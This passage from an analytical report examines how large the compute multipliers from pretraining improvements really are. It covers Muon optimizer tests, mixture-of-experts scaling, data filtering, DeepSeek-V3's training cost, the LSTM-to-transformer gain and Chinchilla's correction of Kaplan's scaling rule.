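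*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, partly supports Qiu and colleagues. Ordinary Muon again gave a gain of about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters, but replacing weight decay with a method called Hyperball raised the gain to between 1.2x and 1.3x. In a network with normalization, the direction of a weight matrix matters, but its overall size barely affects the output. A step of fixed length turns a large matrix less than a small one, so weight decay indirectly controls how fast the model learns by keeping matrices small. Hyperball fixes the size of both the matrix and the step, which directly controls how far the matrix turns. The gain grew with longer training. At least part of the decline at larger sizes was therefore due to how the training recipe handled weight decay.

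They also compared the two optimizers in models of 8 billion parameters, where Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. That would be a compute gain of about 1.7x on the scaling curve of Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated far beyond its data. But the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, and a poorly tuned AdamW could account for much of the difference. The same caution applies to a public contest on a small model, in which AdamW reached the target loss in 5,625 steps and a tuned Muon in 3,325, a ratio of 1.7.

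Another retest, *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), varied the length of training. AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon and 1.3 to 1.7 times as many as SOAP, and these ratios changed little over most training lengths.

| Test of Muon against AdamW | Model size | Muon's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, as Qiu and colleagues report it | 400M–1.5B | 2x |
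| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | up to 520M | about 1.3x |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 1.2B | about 1.1x |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190M–1.4B | about 1.4x |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026, ordinary Muon | 1.2B | about 1.1x |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026, Muon with Hyperball | 1.2B | 1.2x–1.3x |

Even the ranking of optimizers depends on the set-up. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS performed best. Both are descendants of AdamW that don't work on whole matrices. In the smallest models, trained with small batches, AdamW narrowed the gap to Muon and SOAP as training went on. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own results largely to batch size, because AdEMAMix and MARS are good at averaging out noise in the gradient, which helps most when batches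 are small. Wen and colleagues also think some of the learning rates in the benchmark were too low.

Frontier companies train with large batches, and the evidence favours Muon for this kind of training. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW in two much larger models, using up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP per run. One model activates 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and the other activates 8 billion of its 72 billion. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the usual batch size and continued to improve with larger batches, while AdamW did not. This counts against the prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters, although the architectures differ.

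Companies have also begun to use it. Wen and colleagues mention Moonshot's Kimi K2, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. A developer that uses a new optimizer for an expensive run presumably found a gain in its own tests, though not necessarily 2x. Larger batches let a company spread a run over more chips and finish sooner, which may justify switching even if the saving in FLOP is modest.

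### Whether tiny models support the figure of 1.2x

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of Sanderson's co-authors, compared their results with Amodei's three sizes of gain. The median of the seven multipliers from Gundlach and colleagues, counting the one for AdamW over Adam as 1, is SwiGLU's 1.17x, which is close to Amodei's figure of about 1.2x for a small gain.

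The match is partly luck. Two of the largest multipliers, for moving the normalization and for replacing SGD, are measured against methods that are unstable or hard to tune. Frontier companies stopped using such methods years ago, and their researchers now look for improvements on a much better baseline. Putting one old part back into a modern design can also exaggerate what that part contributes, because the rest of the design has changed.

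The experiments also differ in scale, with the largest Muon tests using about 30 million times as much compute as the ablations. Gundlach and colleagues argue that their component gains persist at larger scales, because a modern transformer and one with four older parts had nearly the same scaling exponent, 0.093 against 0.089, in runs of up to roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. But if both curves continued unchanged to 10²² FLOP, even this small difference would make the modern design's advantage 1.5 to 2 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues also found little difference in exponent between SGD and AdamW, whereas *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) found that Muon's loss fell faster than SGD's with more data, in a model of about 100 million parameters. Gains can therefore grow or shrink with scale, and the ablations cannot show which will happen for a particular component.

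The optimizer tests at around a billion parameters are better evidence for the figure of 1.2x. They compare a new method with a strong, carefully tuned baseline, as a company would, and most of their results fall between 1.1x and 1.4x. Other changes to modern designs have helped less. *LeRoPE* reports a gain of 1.034x, and most of the modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested showed no reliable gain. A figure of about 1.2x is therefore believable for a good new component or optimizer at a frontier company, but a typical idea that researchers try yields a much smaller gain.

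## Mixture of experts, training data and faster execution

Developers also save compute by running only part of a network for each token and by choosing better training text. They save time by making chips do the same arithmetic faster. Published multipliers for these changes range from about 1.01x to more than 10x, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers chose to compare.

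### How a mixture of experts works

An ordinary, or dense, transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model, or MoE, replaces the feed-forward network in most layers with many separate networks, called experts, and adds a router, a small trained function that scores every expert for the current token. The layer runs only the few highest-scoring experts and combines their outputs. Beam has 256 experts in each of these layers and runs 8 for each token.

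Training compute then depends on the active parameters alone:

C ≈ 6 × N(active) × D

A developer can add experts without running more of them, which gives the model more room to store what it learns. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that enlarging the pool of experts adds negligible compute. The model matches a dense model in compute when the experts it runs add up to the size of one dense feed-forward network, for example two experts that are each half its size.

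The router can send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained. Developers therefore adjust the scores during training to even out the load. By the end of Beam's pretraining, the busiest expert in a layer handled on average only 1.04 times an equal share of the tokens.

### Why estimates run from under 2x to over 7x

Gundlach and colleagues did not test MoE themselves, because routing and load balancing are hard to get right in tiny models. They used earlier papers to estimate a training gain of 2x or less. Riquelme and colleagues had found slightly less than 2x in image models in 2021, and comparisons at equal compute by He in 2024 suggested substantially less. The paper on OLMoE, an open language model, reported a larger gain, but without a controlled comparison at equal compute. Gundlach and colleagues then used 2x at every scale. They note that researchers have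 found better ways to choose the number of experts since 2023, when the period they studied ends.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), who work on the Ling models at the Chinese company Ant Group, arrived at a much higher figure in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first worked out good learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of data separately for dense and MoE models, so that neither type ran on settings chosen for the other. They then calculated each MoE design's multiplier over a dense model.

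The gain depended mainly on the activation ratio A, the share of experts that run for each token. With compute per token held constant, the loss kept falling as A shrank, down to the lowest value tested, 0.8%. The gain also grew with the training budget C, and it depended on how finely the experts were cut. Tian and colleagues measure fineness as G, twice the width of the model's token vectors divided by the width of an expert. Their fitted formula is approximately

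gain = (A + 0.016)^(−e)

e = 0.0761 log C − 1.23 + 0.117 log G − 0.0167 (log G)²

With base 10 for the logarithm of C and base 2 for that of G, the formula reproduces their main prediction of just over 7x, for A = 3.1%, G = 12 and 10²² FLOP. Other values give the following gains over a dense model:

| Share of experts active | 10¹⁸ FLOP, G = 2 | 10²⁰ FLOP, G = 2 | 10²⁰ FLOP, G = 12 | 10²² FLOP, G = 12 |
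|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4x | 1.7x | 1.9x | 2.4x |
| 12.5% | 1.6x | 2.2x | 2.6x | 3.6x |
| 6.25% | 1.8x | 2.7x | 3.5x | 5.2x |
| 3.1% | 2.1x | 3.3x | 4.6x | 7.2x |

An estimate of 2x or less can therefore be right for small budgets, coarse experts or modest sparsity, while an estimate of 7x can be right for a very sparse model with a large budget. Beam activates 8 of 256 experts, an activation ratio of 3.1%, so the bottom row is more relevant to a current design.

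The last column is an extrapolation, since the experiments behind the formula used at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Tian and colleagues checked the extrapolation with one pair of larger models. The MoE model had 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and the dense model had 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used 7.2 times as much compute. By the paper's formulas, both runs were three to four times longer than compute-optimal, which makes the comparison reasonably even.

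The two models had similar final losses, but the paper is inconsistent about which was lower. According to its introduction, the MoE model had the lower loss, but in the detailed results its loss was about 0.01 higher than the dense model's. On the scaling curve of Gundlach and colleagues, a gap of 0.01 at this scale corresponds to roughly 15% of compute, which would lower the gain from 7.2x to a little over 6x. The MoE model had the better benchmark average, 45.5 against 44.0, but performance was far from equal on some individual benchmarks. The MoE model trailed by 12 points on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and led by 16 on a programming test.

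Earlier studies compared the two designs differently and got different results. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage of MoE fades beyond a certain model size. They trained every model on the same amount of data, which Tian and colleagues argue handicaps MoE because it does best with a smaller active network and more tokens. Ludziejewski and colleagues, by contrast, reported gains above 10x in 2024. They used one group of settings for all their experiments, which can leave some models badly tuned, and their models were twice as sparse as the Ling team's starting design. These explanations are plausible, but they come from a team with a competing result.

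*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) independently supports the direction of the effect. It varied sparsity from 50% to 98.1% and found that higher sparsity lowered the best achievable loss at all five compute budgets tested. Whether the gain must keep growing with compute is less certain. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes conditions in which extra experts mainly change the constant in the scaling law and not the exponent. Under those conditions, the multiplier would stay about the same at every scale.

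All of these figures count FLOP. An MoE model has to keep every expert in memory, including the ones a token doesn't use, and usually has to send tokens between chips to reach the right experts. Tian and colleagues acknowledge leaving out this overhead, so a developer who measured in dollars, as Amodei does, would probably see a gain of less than 7x.

A company could also have found the gain in several steps. At 10²² FLOP, the formula gives 1.5x for cutting the active share from 12.5% to 6.25%, another 1.4x for cutting it to 3.1%, and about 1.4x for making the experts finer, from G = 2 to G = 12. A company that took these steps one at a time would have recorded several gains between Amodei's small and medium sizes, but an outsider comparing the result with a dense model would see a single gain of 7x.

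### Better training text

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and most of the web is poor training material. Reflection AI began with about 111 trillion tokens of English and technical web text and kept fewer than 10 trillion. It removed duplicates, applied simple rules about features such as document length, and then used quality classifiers, which are small models that score each document.

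Reflection AI compared its classifier for English web text with an open one from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a 2024 project by Li and colleagues that compares training datasets. Each classifier sorted the same English web pages into quality levels. The researchers then trained a ladder of models on each sorted version, repeating the better pages more often on the same schedule in both cases. Reflection AI's classifier had an average compute multiplier of 1.35x over DCLM's on general web text.

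Reflection AI also reports that its classifier agreed with quality judgments far better than DCLM's did. On a natural sample of web pages, it scored 0.95 against about 0.60 for DCLM's, where 0.5 is chance. This is weak evidence by itself, because the judge was a language model prompted by the same team, and the classifier had learned from such a judge's labels. The training runs are a much better test, but they cover only English web text, which made up 35% of Beam's training tokens, so they are no reason to expect a 1.35x gain in coding ability from this change.

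A second gain came from repeating better pages more often. Reflection AI divided the English web text into twenty quality levels of equal size and kept the best nine. Its final schedule used the best pages about twice and lower-quality pages less often, for an average of 1.5 passes. This gave a compute multiplier of about 1.1x over sampling all nine levels equally.

The best amount of filtering depended on the size of the run. When the researchers sampled equally from the levels they kept, the smallest models did best with the top three levels and the largest with the top six. A company that set its filter using only small models would throw away too much data for its large ones.

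According to Gundlach and colleagues, Li and colleagues claimed a much larger gain, about 10x, for DCLM's own dataset, although most of the older web datasets in the same study are within 3x of one another at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. A developer who switched between two typical older datasets would therefore have gained at most 3x, and the new dataset's gain reaches 10x only in comparison with a weak old one. Gundlach and colleagues leave data out of their main totals because they consider the evidence too uncertain. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han (2026), and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* both raise the possibility that data accounts for most recent progress.

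### Why loss cannot rank datasets

A model's loss on its own kind of training text is a poor measure of that text's quality, because some writing is easier to predict and so has a lower minimum possible loss. A model trained on millions of near-identical product listings will reach a low loss on further listings but learn little that is useful elsewhere. If another model trained on scientific papers ends with a higher loss, that is partly because papers are harder to predict.

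Testing models on the same text removes the difference in loss floors but still gives an advantage to the dataset most similar to that text. Benchmarks don't fully solve this problem, because a filter that selects pages written like exam questions may raise benchmark scores more than general ability.

The length of the run also matters. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* points out that OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, contains only about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of 450 million parameters would use it up in one pass. A larger model would have to repeat it many times, so the advantage of a bigger collection grows with the budget even if its average page is no better.

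### Tokenizers

A tokenizer saves compute by cutting the same text into fewer pieces. Training takes about 6N FLOP per token, however many letters the token contains, so a tokenizer that needs 20% fewer tokens reduces the compute for training on the same text by 20%, a multiplier of 1.25x. The saving is limited because longer pieces require a larger vocabulary and therefore a larger output layer.

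Gundlach and colleagues take their figure of 1.68x from Ali and colleagues (2024), who found that an inefficient tokenizer can raise training costs by up to 68%. That result concerned multilingual models with tokenizers designed mainly for English, which break words in other languages into many small fragments. A developer whose tokenizer already suits its training text can't expect to gain anything like 1.68x by replacing it.

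### Faster execution without fewer operations

FlashAttention runs faster than ordinary attention, although it uses slightly more FLOP. Ordinary attention writes its table of comparisons between tokens to the chip's main memory and reads it back for the next step, and the arithmetic units are idle for much of that time. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in the fast memory next to the arithmetic units, so it never has to store the whole table. The extra FLOP come from recalculating some scores instead of saving them.

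Low-precision arithmetic also saves time. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which many companies used for training in 2024, can do roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. The number of operations stays the same, but coarser rounding can raise the loss a little. The multiplier in FLOP then falls just below 1, while the multiplier in dollars is well above 1. If a run went 1.4 times as fast but the rounding raised the loss as much as a 3% cut in compute would, the net gain in time would be about 1.36x.

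A large speed-up in one part of the training program can make little difference to the whole. If a part takes up a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Google DeepMind gave an example in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best. AlphaEvolve sped up one kernel, a small program that carries out one type of calculation on a chip, by 23%. The kernel multiplies matrices when Google trains its Gemini models, and the speedup cut total training time by 1%. By the formula, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would have made the whole run no more than about 1.06 times as fast. A 1% saving is still worth a lot of money on a run of this size, but it is a multiplier of only 1.01x, far below the smallest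 of Amodei's sizes.

The same reasoning applies to the 52x speed-up that Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), on a task in which its model Claude has to make a small model's training code run faster. The task measures how fast the code runs, and a gain that large is possible only if the starting code wastes nearly all of the hardware's capacity. Companies don't start frontier runs with code that inefficient, so the result is not a 52x compute multiplier for a frontier model.

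Reflection AI trained Beam on 6,144 chips, which ran at 21% of their theoretical peak after allowing for restarts. Software that reached 100%, which nobody achieves, would have made the run about 4.8 times as fast at the same numerical precision, so a 52x speed-up from better execution alone was physically impossible. Much of the loss in a large run also comes from moving data between thousands of chips, which is hardly a problem for small models. The 52x figure is therefore better evidence of Claude's skill as a programmer than of how much cheaper frontier training can become.

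### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, combined several of these savings. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. Meta had reported 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. That is 11 times as many, but the ratio is not necessarily a compute multiplier.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
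| Design | MoE | dense |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chip hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million |
| FLOP per chip hour | 1.18 × 10¹⁸ | 1.23 × 10¹⁸ |

The two companies got almost the same amount of arithmetic out of each chip hour, so nearly all of the saving came from doing fewer operations. Faster execution also mattered, though less visibly. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, which has slower links between chips. An MoE model depends heavily on those links. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, which probably helped make up for the time lost to the slower links.

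An 11x saving in hours is an 11x multiplier only if the models are equally good and differ only in method. V3 beat Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, which would make the multiplier larger. But the two models were trained on different text, and a benchmark average can hide opposite strengths, as the Ling comparison showed. If any of DeepSeek's training text came from other companies' models, the comparison leaves out part of the compute behind V3's abilities. Amodei mentions reports of this but takes no position on them.

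The choice of Llama as the baseline matters most. Even at Amodei's guess of a 4x improvement a year, five months of progress would account for only about 1.8x. A gap of 11x suggests that Llama 3.1 405B used far more compute than necessary to reach its level of ability. Meta had chosen a dense design, and a very sparse MoE model can match a dense one with several times less compute, without any other improvement.

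Amodei compared DeepSeek-V3 with stronger American models instead, chiefly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With training costs falling about 4x a year, he expected a model of the same quality to cost a third or a quarter as much by the time DeepSeek trained V3. He judged V3 to be about 2x weaker on the scaling curve, meaning it was as good as a model with half the training budget. Multiplying the two gives 6x to 8x, and he concluded that a training cost about 8x lower would have been "totally normal". DeepSeek put V3's training cost at about $6 million, while Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", so the actual ratio was probably about 8x or less.

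Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure for the sake of argument, although he noted that outsiders can check the size of the model but not the number of tokens. He stressed that the $6 million covers training one model, not the research behind it. He credited DeepSeek with real innovations, mainly in engineering efficiency, including ways to push MoE further than before.

His conclusion depends on two numbers he estimated himself. With the older rate of 1.68x a year, a year of progress and a 2x difference in quality would together explain only about a 3.4x lower cost. If Sonnet cost $30 million, the actual difference in cost was 5x, and DeepSeek-V3 would have been ahead of the trend.

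## Gains of ten times or more, and why they depend on the amount of compute

Two changes in language modeling have estimated multipliers well above 10x. One was replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer. The other was correcting how developers divided compute between model size and the amount of training text. Both gains are much larger in big training runs than in ordinary experiments.

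*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an article from the research organization Forethought, calls an efficiency gain scale-dependent if its multiplier changes with the amount of compute. Researchers have to test such a gain at several sizes, and they can only extrapolate beyond the largest test. If a gain is scale-independent, its multiplier is the same at every amount of compute, so a single test at any size can measure it.

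### How different exponents make a multiplier grow

Suppose that the reducible loss of an old method is A₁ × C^−a and that of a new method is A₂ × C^−b. To match an old run that used compute C, the new method needs some smaller amount C′, at which the two reducible losses are equal:

A₂ × C′^−b = A₁ × C^−a

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives

compute multiplier = (A₁ / A₂)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

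If the exponents a and b are equal, the power of C is zero and the multiplier is constant. If b is larger, the new method's loss falls faster, and the multiplier grows with compute as long as both curves hold.

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, from which it predicts what comes next. A transformer can look back at each earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

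LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067

transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 × C^−0.093

Ten times more compute removes about 14% of the LSTM's reducible loss and about 19% of the transformer's. With these values the formula becomes

compute multiplier ≈ C^0.28 / 4,200

so the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

| LSTM's training compute | LSTM's total loss | Compute a transformer needs for the same loss | Multiplier |
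|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 5.26 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7x |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 4.37 | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 26x |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 3.71 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 94x |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.23 | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 340x |

This may explain why two estimates of the same gain can differ by a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues had estimated the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers at about 60x, while Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of roughly 6x to 8x at a loss of 5.3, depending on the method of comparison. On the fitted curves, the multiplier reaches 60x at about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so both figures can be right for different amounts of compute.

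When a gain depends on scale, the multiplier also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. The table fixes the LSTM's budget and compares it with the compute a transformer would need to match its performance. If the transformer's budget is fixed at 10²² FLOP instead, the same two curves imply that an LSTM would need about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, a multiplier of about 3,250x rather than 340x. For the other budgets in the table, this method gives about 15x, 91x and 540x. The two methods agree only when the multiplier is constant, and it isn't always clear which one was used for a published total.

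### How far the LSTM result can be trusted

The experiments behind these curves were small. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, the LSTMs had at most about 20 million, and the final runs took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip introduced in 2017. The largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND approximation. The multiplier there is about 14x, which is direct evidence of a gain that exceeds 10x and is still growing. The last three rows of the table are extrapolations, and the final row extrapolates by a factor of 100,000.

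Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from all improvements up to 2023 at 3,360x, compared with Ho and colleagues' 22,000x. To test how much their results depend on the gap between the two exponents (0.093 − 0.067 = 0.026), they made the gap 25% larger or smaller while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value. The total then ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Forethought's article relies on the first version of the paper, from November 2025, which gave different totals, including 6,930x for the same period.

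The same test on the multiplier alone shows that the range comes from the multiplier at high compute. If the LSTM's exponent changes while its loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP stays fixed, the multiplier at that point is still 7x, but the multiplier at 10²² FLOP changes from 340x to anything from about 130x to 890x. Gundlach and colleagues also changed the exponent without holding any measured loss fixed, and the total then ranged from 17x to 2.16 million x. This test is less useful because it also changes the measured losses.

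A shift of 25% is much larger than the statistical error. The 95% confidence interval on the LSTM's exponent is ±0.001, or about 4% of the gap. But this interval only describes how well a line fits the points. Gundlach and colleagues expect most of the uncertainty to come from other sources, mainly how well they tuned each network.

They tuned the LSTM with some care. For each design they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, in short runs that used 5% of the normal number of tokens, and fitted a rule for how the best learning rate changes with size. They started from a strong 2017 LSTM recipe but dropped one of its main features, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to keep it from memorizing a small dataset. Removing dropout lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. A two-layer LSTM did worse than a one-layer LSTM at every size.

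Still, researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that a thorough search for good settings at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. As with the optimizers, part of the widening gap may come from settings that suit the LSTM less well as it grows.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also depends on the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but did worse on later tokens. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens, which probably hides some of the transformer's advantage. But they also traced the LSTM's errors back through at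 most 32 tokens when adjusting its parameters, which may have widened the gap by making it harder for the LSTM to learn longer connections. They ran no experiment that separates these two effects.

The transformer's advantage therefore very likely exceeds 10x at any budget a company would use today. Whether it is 100x or 1,000x at a given budget is much less certain. These figures exclude the time transformers save by processing all the tokens of a training passage at once, whereas an LSTM must process them in order.

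### Dividing compute between model size and data

Under the approximation C = 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller model on more. Some balance of model size and tokens gives the lowest loss, but for about two years the field used the wrong rule to choose it.

The rule came from Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI. They found that large models learn more from each token than small ones, and concluded that developers should use most of any additional compute to make models larger. In their fit, the best number of parameters grows with compute C as C^0.73, and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. A developer following this rule with ten times more compute would train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text.

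Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, returned to the question with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best division in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked out the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
- They fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, varied the model size within each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss.
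- They fitted a formula for the loss to all the runs.

The three estimates of the exponent for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and training tokens should each grow by a factor of roughly three for every tenfold increase in compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule of the same length for every model and measured losses partway through. A model in the middle of a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, so these measurements made training on fewer tokens look worse than it was. Most of the models in the earlier study were also much smaller. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later research found two more causes: Kaplan and colleagues had left the vocabulary parameters out of their count of model size, and had raised the learning rate over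 the same number of steps at the start of every run.

To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as the company's earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. It also predicted text better on every part of a large test collection, although Hoffmann and colleagues warn that more training text is more likely to include some of the test material. A small part of Chinchilla's advantage came from using AdamW where Gopher had used Adam.

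### From 1.2x to 18x

A comparison at equal compute doesn't give a multiplier, because one would have to know how much more compute Gopher's recipe needed to catch up. Gundlach and colleagues calculate it from the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here 1.69 is the floor, the middle term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the last term is the loss due to limited training text. The calculation takes the formula as correct, works out the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's rule, and asks how little compute the best division would need to reach that loss. The result is

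compute multiplier = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,737.9 / C^0.2482 + 20.337 / C^0.0756)^6.512

| Training compute | Kaplan's rule | Best division by the formula | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.7M parameters, 960M tokens | 10M parameters, 170M tokens | 2.6x |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 50M parameters, 3.3B tokens | 81M parameters, 2.1B tokens | 1.07x |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.4B parameters, 12B tokens | 650M parameters, 26B tokens | 1.2x |
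| 10²² FLOP | 41B parameters, 40B tokens | 5.2B parameters, 320B tokens | 3.4x |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2T parameters, 140B tokens | 41B parameters, 4T tokens | 18x |

The two rules nearly agree around 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the multiplier is almost exactly 1. Kaplan's rule makes models too small at smaller compute budgets and too large at larger ones.

Between 10²⁰ and 10²⁴ FLOP, the gain from the same correction grows from 1.2x to well above 10x, covering all three of Amodei's sizes of gain. A company that tested it only at 10²⁰ FLOP and measured 1.2x would have greatly underestimated its value for a frontier run. Testing at several increasing scales, as Reflection AI does, would have given some warning, because the multiplier rises to about 1.8x at 10²¹ FLOP and 3.4x at 10²².

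This gain grows for a different reason than the transformer's. The network and the formula for its loss are the same under both rules, but Kaplan's rule departs further from the best division of compute as budgets increase. In very large runs, the shortage of text accounts for nearly all of the reducible loss under Kaplan's rule. That loss then falls only as C^−0.076, compared with C^−0.154 under the best division, so the result eventually looks just like a difference in exponents.

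Gundlach and colleagues also offer a simpler version of their formula for large budgets, which omits the term for model size. It gives a gain of only about 9.5x at 10²⁴ FLOP. The omitted term is still about 9% of the bracketed sum at that budget, and because the sum is raised to the power of 6.5, leaving the term out changes the result by nearly a factor of two. The full formula is therefore the better choice.

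The formula's constants are also uncertain. They come from the third of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, which favours smaller models than the other two. For Gopher's budget, the optimal size is about 40 billion parameters under the formula and 67 billion under the first method. If the best models are larger than the formula implies, Kaplan's rule was closer to correct and the gain was probably smaller than 18x. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the formula, also cites evidence that the best split of compute between parameters and data depends on data quality, with better text favouring fewer tokens per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues report that the replication, which used the original data, put the floor on the loss at 1.8 instead of 1.69.

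### What developers had really been doing

The 18x figure assumes that developers would have followed Kaplan's rule exactly, but few seem to have done so. Kaplan and colleagues noted that researchers usually trained smaller models for longer than the rule recommended, because of hardware limits. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and other companies then used about the same amount for models of very different sizes.

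One can put the real sizes of these models into the loss formula and compare the result with what Kaplan's rule would have prescribed for the same compute:

| Model | Parameters and tokens used | Kaplan's rule at the same compute | Gain over the real model | Gain over Kaplan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175B, 300B | 510B, 100B | 3x | 11x |
| Gopher | 280B, 300B | 720B, 120B | 4x | 13x |
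| MT-NLG | 530B, 270B | 1.1T, 130B | 6x | 17x |

Switching to the best division was thus a gain of about 3x to 6x for the companies that made these models. In Amodei's terms, that is between a medium and a very large gain. Chinchilla achieved almost all of this gain, but by the same formula it used about 1.2 times as much compute as the best division would have needed to reach the same loss.

The gain would have kept growing if companies had made their models larger without adding text. With 300 billion tokens, the last term of the formula is 0.25, so no model, however large, could have reached a loss below about 1.94. The best division of compute between model size and text reaches that loss with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than Gopher used. For any lower loss, the multiplier over a developer who stayed at 300 billion tokens would have been infinite.

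Developers also don't follow the new rule closely today. The rule is usually quoted as about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher used one or two. Companies deliberately train many models far beyond that ratio, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once it has users. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, used nearly 40 tokens per parameter. This gives up part of the saving in training compute in order to save on running the model later, so a multiplier based only on training compute includes the loss but not the later saving.

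### Other gains that grow or shrink with compute

Mixture-of-experts models are probably a third example. Gundlach and colleagues treat their gain as a constant 2x, but the Ling team found that it grows with compute. Forethought cites a second study, of models with many small experts, that found the same pattern and estimated a gain of about 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two studies differ on how fast the gain grows, but if it does grow with compute, scale-dependent changes account for an even larger share of past progress than Gundlach and colleagues calculate.

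A multiplier can also shrink with more compute. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that discarding low-quality text helps when compute is scarce but helps less as compute grows, until it is best to keep everything. Reflection AI saw a milder version of this in its own filtering tests.

Scale dependence also affects which ideas researchers notice. If an idea gives a 1.02x gain in a small run and a 5x gain in a large one, the gain in the small run would be too small to distinguish from noise. Forethought argues that such ideas become easier to find as compute budgets grow, because even a clumsy version then beats a well-tuned baseline. In its example, nobody has yet invented the transformer, but anyone who tried a badly built one at today's scale would still see that it was far better than an LSTM.

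### The same models, measured against different baselines

If a multiplier depends on the amount of compute, the apparent speed of progress depends on the baseline method. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that keep the same design but use more compute each year. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but its multiplier relative to a dense transformer stays at 2x, which is a 0% rate of improvement.

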